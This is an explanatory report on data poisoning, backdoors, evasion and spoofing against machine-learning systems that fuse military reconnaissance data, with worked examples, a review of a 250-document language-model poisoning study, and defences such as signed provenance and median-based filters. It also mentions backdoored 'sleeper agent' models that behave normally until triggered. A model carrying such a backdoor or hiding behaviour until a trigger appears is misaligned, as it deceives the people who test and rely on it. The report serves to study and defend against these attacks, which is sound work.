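# Data Poisoning and Adversarial Manipulation of AI Systems That Fuse Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Data

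## How machine learning combines reconnaissance data, and where an adversary can interfere

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the collection and processing of information about an adversary or an area for military and intelligence use. The information comes from cameras and radars on satellites and drones, from radio receivers, from the position broadcasts of ships and aircraft, and from written reports. For most of the field's history, analysts compared these sources by hand. Armed forces now give part of that work to machine learning models, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. Combining data or conclusions from several sources into one estimate is called fusion. An adversary who can alter the data during a model's training or use may be able to alter the estimate.

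### What each source measures

Electro-optical (EO) imagery comes from cameras that use visible or near-visible light. It shows shape, colour and markings, so a person can check it easily, but it depends on reflected light, and cloud or darkness can leave an analyst with no usable image. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) provides its own illumination by sending out microwave pulses from a moving platform, and builds a detailed image from the echoes. It works by day or night and through cloud. The image maps echo strength, so it doesn't show colour or painted markings such as a ship's name. It also has a grainy texture called speckle, which arises where echoes from many small surfaces interfere with one another. *Deep Learning in Multimodal Remote Sensing Data Fusion* (2022) says speckle may severely restrict the practical use of SAR.

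Signals intelligence (SIGINT) is information from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. A receiver can measure the frequency, timing and direction of a transmission, and analysts can sometimes recover its content. A ship that keeps radio silence gives them nothing to intercept. A bearing points to the transmitter, which may not be aboard the ship that analysts associate with it.

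Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their name, type and position by radio. The position is accurate to several metres, but all the data comes from the ship's own equipment, and a receiver has no built-in way to verify the sender. Open-source text (news, social media, port notices, company records) covers matters that no sensor measures, such as who owns a cargo. It records what somebody wrote, which may be late or copied from another source.

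### One ship, from radar echo to summary

Suppose a cargo ship passes through a strait at night under cloud. Cameras are useless, but a radar satellite passes overhead at 02:04.

*SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of models for this situation. A neural network draws a box around each probable ship in the radar image, estimates its length and width, and assigns it to one of three classes: general cargo, bulk carrier or fishing vessel. A simpler model then estimates gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, by comparing the ship with known vessels of similar size and class. Tonnage matters because international conventions require AIS only on ships above 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, ships above 500 on other voyages, and all passenger ships, with warships exempt. If the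 estimate is above the threshold and no AIS record matches, the software flags a possible dark vessel, a ship that has switched off its transponder to avoid notice.

Errors grow along this chain even when nobody interferes. On a public set of sharp images, the network's F1 score, which penalises both missed ships and false alarms, was 85.7%. On a small private set with pixels ten metres wide, the score fell to 79.6%, and the average error in length rose from under 8% to 18%. The tonnage model's average error for those ships was 14% when the researchers gave it their true dimensions, but 58% when they gave it the network's estimates. An error of that size would put a ship of 400 gross tonnage at about 170 or 630, on either side of the legal threshold.

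The next step is to match the radar detection to a report. The ship's AIS messages arrived at 02:00 and 02:10, so the software has to work out where the ship should have been when the radar passed. For radar time $t_s$ between message times $t_1$ and $t_2$, a straight-line estimate of position is

$$p(t_s) = p(t_1) + \frac{t_s - t_1}{t_2 - t_1}\,[p(t_2) - p(t_1)],$$

which here puts the ship four-tenths of the way along. The software then looks for a detection within some tolerance of that point. The tolerance cannot be very small, because SAR processing displaces a moving ship in the image, often by hundreds of metres. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) adds that a straight line may serve for a cooperative ship and mislead for a suspicious one, and cautions against labelling an unmatched echo a dark vessel unless the rule for matching is on record.

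Tracking joins successive reports into a path. In the simplest form of the usual method, the Kalman filter, software predicts the next position and then moves its estimate part of the way towards the new report:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K\,(\text{report} - \text{prediction}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}.$$

$P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ the variance of the report, so the more accurate source gets the greater weight. If the prediction and a radar position both have a typical error of 500 metres, $K$ is one half. An AIS position with a typical error of 10 metres gives a $K$ above 0.999, so the track moves almost all the way to the reported position. But $R$ accounts only for unintentional error, so a false AIS position gets the same small $R$, and therefore the same weight, as a true one. Trackers commonly reject reports that lie too far from the prediction,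 but they still accept false positions that are close enough to it.

The last step is the summary. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a system that combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts and presents analysts with a ranked target list, with confidence levels, sourcing and an estimate of collateral damage. In the strait, the output might be a single line reading "undeclared cargo vessel, medium confidence." An analyst who reads only that line has no way to notice the 58% error in tonnage or the choice of matching tolerance behind it.

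### Joining pixels, features or conclusions

*AI-Driven HSI* (2025) lists three levels at which software can fuse sources: raw data, features and decisions. Here $x_1$ is a camera image of the strait and $x_2$ is a radar image.

Fusion of raw data computes the answer from both images at once, $y = f(x_1, x_2)$. Engineers must first align the images so that each pixel covers the same patch of sea, which is hard when the ship has moved between the two passes. This method preserves even faint correlations between the sensors, but it does not keep their data separate. As *Deep Learning in Multimodal Remote Sensing Data Fusion* describes, many methods use radar data to generate a cloud-free optical image of a place that was under cloud when the camera passed. The result looks like a photograph, but part of it is generated from radar data, so a false radar echo could appear in it as a ship.

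Feature fusion first uses a trained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, such as responses to edges, textures or shapes, and then merges the lists: $y = g(\phi_1(x_1), \phi_2(x_2))$. This keeps the patterns that helped in training and drops the rest, usually including any human-readable record of what each sensor contributed. *Image Fusion in Remote Sensing* (2024) describes the key to the approach as learning a common space in which features from different sources combine without conflict of evidence. This is sensible when the data from every sensor is trustworthy, but it can remove a conflict between camera and radar that may be a defender's only visible sign of tampering.

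Fusion of conclusions draws a conclusion from each source separately, then combines them with a rule: $y = D(d_1(x_1), d_2(x_2))$. *Land use/land cover classification of fused Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 imageries* (2023) divides the rules into hard ones, such as requiring at least M of N sources to agree, and soft ones, such as Bayesian combination of probabilities. An analyst can see which source disagreed, but the evidence behind each conclusion is lost. For example, suppose camera and radar each assign a 40% probability to a faint ship, and ships appear in 5% of such scenes. Under a hard rule with a 50% cut-off, neither source reports a ship. Under Bayes' rule, the same two estimates combine to about 89% if the sources err independently. An adversary who can influence both sources breaks that assumption.

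So no level is safest in general. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) cites some papers in which models that combine modalities (kinds of data) resist attack somewhat better, and others in which they fail when all modalities are attacked at once. NIST lists the question as an open challenge.

### The Maven Smart System

Among working systems of this kind, the American one is the most fully described in public. Project Maven began in 2017 to help analysts with drone video they had no time to watch. Its main product today is the Maven Smart System, a software platform from Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version US Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 data sources, and the number has since grown considerably. Vision models find possible targets in satellite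 or drone video and mark them with yellow boxes on a map, where a person can confirm or reject them. The same map shows radar, signals intelligence and documents. Language models answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. This resembles fusing conclusions more than fusing pixels, though the public descriptions don't make clear how much fusion happens inside individual models.

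The figures for Maven's use come from officials. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the campaign against Iran. In September he said this took 38 days, which works out to about 340 targets a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that remark and another official's count of users, which rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September. On 1 October the Marine Corps signed a licence that opens the system to all its commands. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) also reports officials' claim that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

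These numbers measure volume, and none is an error rate. The claims about speed are also imprecise. Stanley's written statement says on one page that Maven cuts targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and on the next that it cuts the time to synchronise targeting "from weeks to hours".

The Pentagon is also concentrating its work on Maven. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes Stanley as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) carries Reuters' account of a 9 March memo ordering that Maven become a program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. In August a Pentagon official still described the department as evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*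 (2026). Analysts used to waste a lot of time moving between eight screens, but a corrupted feed that would have stayed on one of those screens now reaches everyone who uses the shared map.

### Where interference can enter

In the strait, an adversary has five places to work.

| Point of interference | Example | When it acts | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Radar images of tankers carry the label "fishing vessel" | Before use, or at an update | Data poisoning |
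| Scene | The crew changes the ship's outline so that the detector misses it | During use | Evasion |
| Signal | A transmitter broadcasts the position of a ship that is not there | During use | Spoofing |
| Stored record | An intruder edits the ship's history in a database | After collection, before use | Spoofing; poisoning if a model later trains on the record |
| Retrieved document | A planted news report reaches the language model that writes the summary | During use | Spoofing; indirect prompt injection if the text contains hidden instructions |

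NIST distinguishes data poisoning from evasion by when the attack occurs. In data poisoning, the adversary inserts or modifies part of the training data, and the model is wrong from then on. Evasion occurs once the model is in use, when the adversary alters an input to make the unmodified model err. A backdoor attack involves both stages. The adversary plants a behaviour during training and later activates it by placing a chosen trigger in the input, so the adversary usually needs to be able to alter both the training data and the data the model receives afterwards.

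Spoofing differs from both because it can succeed without any model making a mistake. A false AIS message is correctly formatted, and software that plots the ship at the reported position is working as intended. Making the model more accurate therefore doesn't help, and someone has to compare the message with another source. A dummy ship, which is an old military decoy, is closer to spoofing than to evasion because it fools people as well as models. An evasion attack in the strict sense exploits a peculiarity of the model, and NIST notes that people often still classify the altered image correctly.

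False signals sent to deceive a system in operation can also end up in later training data. Radar images do not come labelled with ship types, so researchers often take the types from AIS. Paltrinieri and colleagues took their ship classes from a public dataset of radar images matched with AIS data, and they labelled their private test set by assigning AIS messages to candidate ships in the images. If a ship broadcasts a false type, its image can be mislabelled in a later training set, whether or not anyone on board planned it. Military systems may be exposed in the same way. Stanley's statement describes planned regional computing centres that would adjust models to local data, including the equipment in a region and the dialects in its intercepted signals. Much of that data would come from the forces under observation.

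### Aims, access and knowledge

An adversary may want to hide something, which requires a false negative (the system fails to report something that is there), or to create a decoy, which requires a false positive (the system reports something that is not there). It may also want to steer a conclusion while leaving every detection correct. For example, the system may identify and locate a ship correctly, but a forged record of port calls makes a weapons shipment look like routine trade. NIST would class all of these as integrity violations, in which the output serves the attacker's objective.

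An adversary may instead aim to destroy analysts' trust in the system. This may take fewer resources than deceiving them, because the adversary gains when analysts discover the falsehoods. After seeing enough false ships, analysts begin to discount the real ones. The nearest category in NIST's taxonomy is availability breakdown, though its definition concerns timely and reliable access to a service, which a system can provide even while its users ignore it. An adversary can also attack availability by force. Stanley reports that Iranian drone and missile strikes were aimed at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the campaign.

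NIST's taxonomy covers attackers who can control the training data, the labels, the model, its source code or the data it receives in use, as well as attackers who can query the model and see its answers. An attacker in a civilian setting often has to work to gain control of the input, but in reconnaissance the adversary already has some control because it owns the ships, operates the radios and writes some of the text. The adversary usually lacks query access. Maven's language models, for example, run on classified networks, according to CSIS, so an outsider cannot submit a test document and read the reply.

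An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where it knows the training data and the model's design, to black-box, where it knows little or nothing, with many cases in between. Secrecy limits what an attacker knows about a military system, but by less than one might expect. NIST describes attacks that an adversary develops on its own model and then transfers to the target. Thousands of radar images of ships are public, and Paltrinieri and colleagues have published their code, so any competent laboratory could build a substitute detector. It is much less certain how well an attack developed on that substitute would work against a classified model trained on different images.

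### Evidence from the field and from experiments

Many ships do not broadcast their positions. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) matched radar detections with AIS and found that non-broadcasting vessels accounted for about 35% of longline fishing activity north of Madagascar between September 2019 and January 2020, and for about 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 72–76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels are not publicly tracked. On that estimate, a picture built on AIS alone would miss most of them, though some may not be required to carry AIS, so their absence does not prove deceit. False ship positions and physical decoys are also documented, but public accounts seldom make clear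 whether they deceived a machine-learning system or only the people and receivers around it.

The evidence for evasion is experimental. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and have caused a vision model to misread road signs by putting stickers on them. NIST counts such work as a demonstration under real-world conditions, but the targets were not military.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the technical failures they list, among them poisoned training data and backdoored "sleeper agents" that behave normally until a trigger appears, have occurred in experiments with advanced models and could plausibly affect military ones. Their worst case, a model that passes its tests and then selects allied forces as targets, is hypothetical. Neither they nor CSIS nor Stanley's testimony reports a case of an adversary poisoning a military fusion system. The lack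 of public cases is weak evidence that none exist, because an armed force that found one would have good reason to keep quiet, and a well-made backdoor shows no sign of its presence until the trigger appears.

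## Corrupting the data a model learns from

Data poisoning works because training gives a false example the same weight as a true one. By corrupting the training data, an adversary can influence a fusion system months before it processes its first real image, without needing access to the finished model.

### Training as averaging, poisoning as a choice of data

A training example consists of an input $x$, such as a radar image, and a label $y$, such as "tanker". The model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. A training program changes them to make the average error over all the examples as small as it can:

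$$\hat\theta(D) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big).$$

$D$ is the training set and $|D|$ is the number of examples in it. $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's answer for input $x$, and the loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the answer departs from the label, whether or not the label is true. "Arg min" means the parameter values that give the lowest average loss. These values are written $\hat\theta(D)$ because different data would produce a different model.

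The poisoner's problem has that formula inside it:

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}}\ A\big(\hat\theta(D_c \cup D_p)\big).$$

$D_c$ is the clean data and $D_p$ is the data the attacker adds. $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of additions the attacker can manage, for example at most 50 images, all of which must look ordinary. $A$ measures how well the result serves the attacker, perhaps as the share of hostile ships that the trained model calls harmless. The problem has two levels because the attacker chooses the data (the outer level) expecting the defender to find the best parameters for whatever data arrives (the inner level).

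Finding an exact solution takes a lot of computation, because in principle the attacker has to train a new model to test each candidate set. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) surveys ways to reduce that computation. One method works backwards through the training steps to calculate how a small change in a poisoned example would alter the finished model, but it produces only one such example at a time. Another trains a second network, which generates poisoned examples up to 239 times faster. Many of the attacks in the survey assume that the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, which few adversaries of a military system would know. But a fairly good $D_p$, worked out on a substitute model or by common sense, may be enough for an adversary.

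### A threshold that moves

Suppose a classifier labels radar returns as benign or hostile by echo strength alone. Its training set holds 100 benign returns with a mean strength of 4 and 100 hostile returns with a mean of 10. Training finds the two means, and the classifier puts its threshold at their midpoint, 7, so it labels a return of 7.5 as hostile.

An adversary now adds 25 returns of value 12 with the label "benign". The benign mean becomes

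$$\frac{100\times 4 + 25\times 12}{125} = 5.6,$$

and the threshold moves to $(5.6+10)/2 = 7.8$. The hostile return of 7.5 now passes as benign, although nobody has altered that return, the classifier's code or any of the original 200 examples.

The shift in the threshold barely lowers overall accuracy. If hostile and benign returns are each normally distributed around their true means with a standard deviation of 1.5, the classifier misses 2.3% of hostile returns at the old threshold and 7.1% at the new one. False alarms on benign returns fall from 2.3% to 0.6%. On a clean test set with equal numbers of each, accuracy therefore drops only from 97.7% to 96.2%, even though missed threats triple. An engineer might well attribute the 1.5-point loss to a noisy batch of data.

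This is a toy example, but researchers have used very similar ones. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a US Marine Corps thesis, compared poisoning with evasion on simulated two-class data, using simple classifiers. One of them, linear discriminant analysis, puts its boundary at this same midpoint when the two classes have equal sizes and spreads.

The toy also shows why the choice of poison matters as much as the amount:

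| What the adversary does | Benign mean | Hostile mean | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.00 | 10.00 | 7.00 |
| Adds 25 returns of value 12, labelled benign | 5.60 | 10.00 | 7.80 |
| Adds 10 returns of value 24, labelled benign | 5.82 | 10.00 | 7.91 |
| Relabels 20 hostile returns of value 12 as benign | 5.33 | 9.50 | 7.42 |
| Relabels 20 hostile returns of value 8 as benign | 4.67 | 10.50 | 7.58 |

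Ten extreme returns do slightly more damage than 25 moderate ones, but a simple filter would catch a return of 24, which is six times the benign average.

### False labels and true ones

The last two rows of the table show label flipping, in which the attacker changes only the labels of the inputs. Here, relabelling weak hostile returns as benign moves the threshold further than relabelling strong ones, because removing strong returns from the hostile class lowers that class's mean and cancels part of the shift. The weak returns are also the ones an inspector would most easily believe to be benign.

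Ramirez and colleagues distinguish flipping labels at random, which lowers accuracy across all classes, from flipping labels to target one class, which leaves overall accuracy mostly intact. They describe an attack that used optimisation to choose which labels to flip and multiplied the error of two-class models by 6.0 on handwritten digits, 4.5 on spam and 2.8 on breast cancer records. In another attack, a single poisoned example raised the error of a digit classifier to between 15% and 20%. Both attackers knew the algorithm and the training data, and the models were small and old in design, so the results show the worst case and are weak evidence about a modern detector trained on thousands of images.

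In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct. In the published versions, the attacker alters a picture of, say, a fishing boat too slightly for a person to notice, but so that its features (the list of numbers a network computes from it) are close to those of a particular tanker. Training then places the altered picture on the "fishing" side of the boundary, as its label requires, and the network classifies the tanker as a fishing boat too. The attacker needs access to the image files and a good idea of how the network computes features.

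In reconnaissance, an adversary can use a cruder method because it controls part of the scene. It could produce the 25 returns of value 12 by sending out 25 real fishing boats fitted with metal reflectors that strengthen their echoes. The label "benign" would be true of every boat, and an inspector who checked the labels against photographs would find nothing wrong. The sample would still do damage, because it would contain a much higher proportion of strongly reflecting fishing boats than is normal at sea.

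### Backdoors, and what an accuracy test measures

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) credits BadNets with showing that a small number of poisoned examples can implant a backdoor, which stays inactive until its trigger appears in the input. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests a basic version of this attack. The experimenters randomly selected 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images from outside a target class, added a white 3×3-pixel square to the bottom right corner of each, and changed the label to the target class, leaving the rest of the training set unchanged.

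Clean examples still dominate the average error, so training produces a model that behaves normally on ordinary images. Every training image with the square is labeled as the target class, so the quickest way to reduce the error on those images is to learn that the square means that class. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) points out that the attacker wants low error on the clean data as much as the defender does. This shared goal makes a backdoor hard to find by looking at accuracy.

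The arithmetic is simple. If a model is right on a share $a$ of ordinary inputs and a share $b$ of inputs with the trigger, and a fraction $q$ of the test set carries the trigger, the test reports

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-q)\,a + q\,b.$$

The attacker chose the trigger because it is rare, so $q$ is zero or close to it. If a model is right on 96% of ordinary images and 5% of triggered ones, and one test image in 10,000 carries the trigger, the measured accuracy is 95.99%. The tester could make the test set a hundred times larger and still learn almost nothing about $b$.

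The 2026 experiment therefore includes a second test. The researchers stamp the square onto test images from outside the target class and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of these images for which the model gives the target answer. They exclude images from the target class because the model could give that answer correctly without responding to the square. The researchers could run this test because they had designed the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot.

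*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) found the same pattern in software that decides whether a camera is looking at a live face or a picture of one. Images with the trigger could pass as live, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Detection methods varied in their resistance, so the attack's success rate on one model does not reliably predict its success rate on another.

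In reconnaissance, the trigger also has to show up in the sensor's data. A symbol painted on a hull could work against a model that processes camera images, but radar does not record paint. A trigger for a radar model would have to change the echo in much the same way from several viewing angles.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. This would make the largest models the safest, because they train on the most data and so would take the most poisoned samples to corrupt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

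The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

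Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. This was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. To measure success, the researchers gave each trained model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of its output. They treated an increase of more than 50 as a clear sign that the output had broken down.

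The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but this more than twentyfold difference had little effect on the outcome.

The radar threshold, by contrast, moves less when there is more clean data. If the benign class held 10,000 returns instead of 100, the same 25 false ones would move the threshold from 7 to just 7.01. The difference is probably because clean returns pull the benign mean back towards 4, whereas clean documents don't contain the trigger phrase and so don't affect what the model does after it. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

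The result held in some variations of the experiment. The team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true when the team fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller, specialised set) to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger seldom set off the backdoors.

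These results are far from showing that a reconnaissance system could be poisoned in the same way. Gibberish is among the easiest behaviours to plant and for a user to notice. An adversary would want something like a summary that leaves out one ship but is otherwise sound, and the study does not report how many documents that would take. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviour or for models larger than 13 billion parameters, which most current commercial models probably are. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov nevertheless told its defence readers that 250 documents suffice for a model "of any size". The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product, and in the language-switching experiment more training on clean text slowly weakened them.

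The study also did not test image models. Collections of labelled radar images are small by comparison. In a set of 5,000, 250 poisoned images would be 5%, which an attacker would struggle to slip in and an inspector might notice. Anthropic adds that attackers' main obstacle has been getting access to the training set, and needing few poisoned documents does not give them that access. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always have made the page longer.

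### Routes into the training set

Language models and many image models learn from material collected automatically from the public web. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, describes two weaknesses that researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich demonstrated in 2023. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys a lapsed address can replace the picture behind it. The researchers estimated that controlling 0.01% of such a collection would cost about 60 dollars. Wikipedia releases copies of itself on a predictable schedule, so an edit made just before a copy is taken enters the training data even if a volunteer reverses it an hour later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could alter about 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. According to Souly and colleagues, that would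 corrupt some 0.27% of a common training collection, over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up in their largest model's data.

Most military imagery is not on the public web, and outsiders can't easily tell how much public data a classified model was trained on. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, writes that the United States is particularly exposed to poisoning because its military work relies on open-source, commercial and foreign datasets, though he doesn't name any.

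An adversary can also corrupt the labels. Developers often pay outside workers to label images, for example by drawing boxes around thousands of ships. The usual safeguard is a majority vote, which works well against careless mistakes. If three workers each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong in under 3% of cases. But if two of the three collude, they always win the vote. Hershkovitz cites a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which 25–35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable, and infers that a coordinated 3–5% of annotators could systematically change a model. The inference is plausible for a model that few people check, but the study measured careless survey answers and did not test a trained model.

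Developers also usually download a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it on their own data, and a backdoor in the original may survive the fine-tuning. Hershkovitz writes that defence and intelligence agencies frequently do this with public models. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon also gives its staff access to commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil. In both cases, military users can carefully inspect their own data and still inherit a fault from data they have never seen.

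The last route opens after deployment, when engineers retrain a model on data from the field. Stanley's plan for regional computing centres includes such retraining to adjust models to local equipment and dialects. Models need these updates because one that never adapts will fail as the adversary changes, but the adversary also produces some of the data used to make them. It can repeat a harmless-looking pattern for months so that the model becomes less sensitive to it with each update, and this slow loss of sensitivity will look like the normal drift of an ageing model.

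### When ship broadcasts label radar images

An adversary can plant false labels in training data without access to the labels. Ramirez and colleagues describe an old attack on spam filters in which the attacker sends ordinary emails from a blacklisted address. The victim's own filter automatically labels them as spam because of the sender, later trains on them, and learns to block ordinary mail.

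Ship recognition has a similar rule. Few experts can identify a ship's type from a radar image by eye, so dataset builders often take the type from AIS broadcasts. Paltrinieri and colleagues used such labels. The builder matches each broadcast to a radar echo, as in the strait, then crops a small image around the echo and labels it with the broadcast type.

If a group of tankers with an unusual deck structure broadcasts "fishing vessel" for a year, each radar pass can add a genuine image of that structure, labelled "fishing vessel", to a training dataset without anyone breaking into it. A network trained on the dataset may learn the association, and the deck structure then works as a trigger. A ship that broadcasts a false position can do similar damage by attaching its true type to the wrong radar echo, though these errors are more scattered and more likely to average out.

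If the builder also takes the test labels from AIS, the test will count the corrupted model as correct when it classifies one of these tankers as a fishing vessel, and will count a better model as wrong for recognising the tanker. Once the corrupted model is in service, an analyst who sees "fishing vessel" from both the radar classifier and the AIS message will take this as confirmation by two sensors, although the classifier learned its answer from AIS.

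Ships that do not broadcast on AIS can also distort the training data, because their radar echoes get no label. If the builder drops unlabelled echoes, the training set leaves out the ships that avoid notice. If the builder counts them as background, the detector learns to ignore them. This could happen on a large scale without a deliberate attack, since Paolo and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels are not publicly tracked. Careful builders have people review the echoes that match no broadcast. This helps with missing ships but less with false ship types, because builders rely on AIS for types that reviewers cannot reliably tell apart.

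It is uncertain how many false broadcasts an adversary would need. The count of 250 comes from work on text, and radar images vary with speckle, viewing angle and pixel size, which could keep a model from learning a weak association. The adversary would also have to keep broadcasting the false type for as long as the builder collects data, which gives port authorities and other observers time to notice it.

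### The INSS primer and its cases

Hershkovitz makes the strongest claim that poisoning is a present danger, calling it "a practical method for contaminating the information base" of institutions that rely on AI. Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the research arm of its Ministry of Defense supported the work, a primer that presents four cases as real-world examples.

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users coordinated to feed it racist material, and within 16 hours and some 96,000 tweets it was posting tweets that denied the Holocaust. This was a crude but real attack on a working system. Microsoft never disclosed the technical details, so it is unclear how much the abuse changed the model itself.

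The Pravda network is a group of more than 180 pro-Kremlin sites that imitate news outlets. Investigators found over 1,900 links to it in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian. This is good evidence that the network's material reached a source on which language models train. The primer also claims that the operation "successfully poisons" training data, citing chatbots that repeated the network's content without warnings. But a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page it has just read, even if the page never affected its training. Web search explains ExecutiveGov's report that chatbots cite the network's sites at least as well as poisoned training data does.

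The other two cases are research. One is the work on lapsed web addresses and Wikipedia copies. The other is a 2018 study that solved the two-level problem for a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow margin between too little and too much. According to the primer, the poisoned data changed the predicted doses for 75% of patients by an average of 93%. This was a controlled study, and no patient received a dose from the model.

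None of the four cases is military, and only Tay and the Pravda network involved real adversaries. The primer says elsewhere that poisoning attacks remain "largely theoretical in deployed LLMs", which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion. Its reconnaissance examples, such as enemy vehicles labelled as civilian trucks or a painted symbol that makes a ship "friendly", are illustrations. It also uses a well-known experiment with a sticker on a stop sign to show how a trigger might activate hidden poisoning, but the attack in the study it cites deceived a normally trained model, so it was evasion rather than poisoning. For its warning about reconnaissance models, the primer cites works including *Attacking and Deceiving Military AI Systems* (2023), from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, and Conti's article.

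People have cheaply put false material into public data collections, so that kind of attack can fairly be called "practical". There is much less evidence that attackers can cause a chosen error in a military model. Conti wants the United States to poison its adversaries' models covertly, and thinks a recruited engineer inside the adversary's programme would offer the best chance of success at the highest risk. Yet even he warns against saying that corrupted data will "ensure misidentification", and says instead that it "may statistically increase the likelihood" of it.

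## Finding and limiting corrupted training data

The earliest chance to stop a poisoned example is when someone stores or downloads it. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second image with the same hash. A curator who publishes a list of image addresses can include each image's hash, so that anyone who downloads the images can recompute the hashes and discard the files that don't match. This stops an attacker who buys a lapsed web address and replaces the image there, because the attacker can't change the hash in the curator's list.

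An intruder who can edit both the picture and the list of hashes could replace both. A digital signature makes this detectable. The curator computes the signature from the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends that curators sign original data and that whoever revises it sign the revision. It also recommends a signed, append-only ledger of provenance (where data came from and what was done to it), so that nobody can alter the history unnoticed. Even a harmless crop changes an image's hash, so engineers store the cropped version as a new entry. Before each training run, they check the database's certificate. If the check fails, they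 abort the run and audit the whole database.

A signature proves that data has not changed since it was signed, but not that the data was true when it was collected. If a tanker broadcasts "fishing vessel" and an engineer signs a radar image with that label a minute later, the signature is valid even though the label is false. NSA and its partners acknowledge that content credentials, which are signed metadata on a media file's origin and edits, are not enough on their own for a user to determine whether the content is "true". Provenance records become more useful after someone exposes the tanker, because engineers can then search the ledger for every image whose label came from its broadcasts.

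### Screening examples before training

The simplest screen removes examples that lie far from the rest of their class, but an attacker can defeat it by planting enough outliers to inflate the standard deviation. In the earlier toy classifier example, the 100 benign radar returns have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the attacker adds 25 returns of 12. Measured against the clean returns alone, a value of 12 is more than five standard deviations from the mean. But the defender doesn't know which returns are clean and has to use all 125, which have a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. The planted returns are then only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, so a filter that removes everything beyond three would keep them all.

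A filter that uses medians works better because 25 extreme values barely change the median. It replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the typical distance from the median, rescaled to match a standard deviation. The planted returns then lie about 3.6 of these rescaled units from the median, and the filter removes them. It still passes the 20 weak hostile returns of value 8 that an adversary relabelled as benign, which lie less than two units from the median and moved the threshold by more than half a point.

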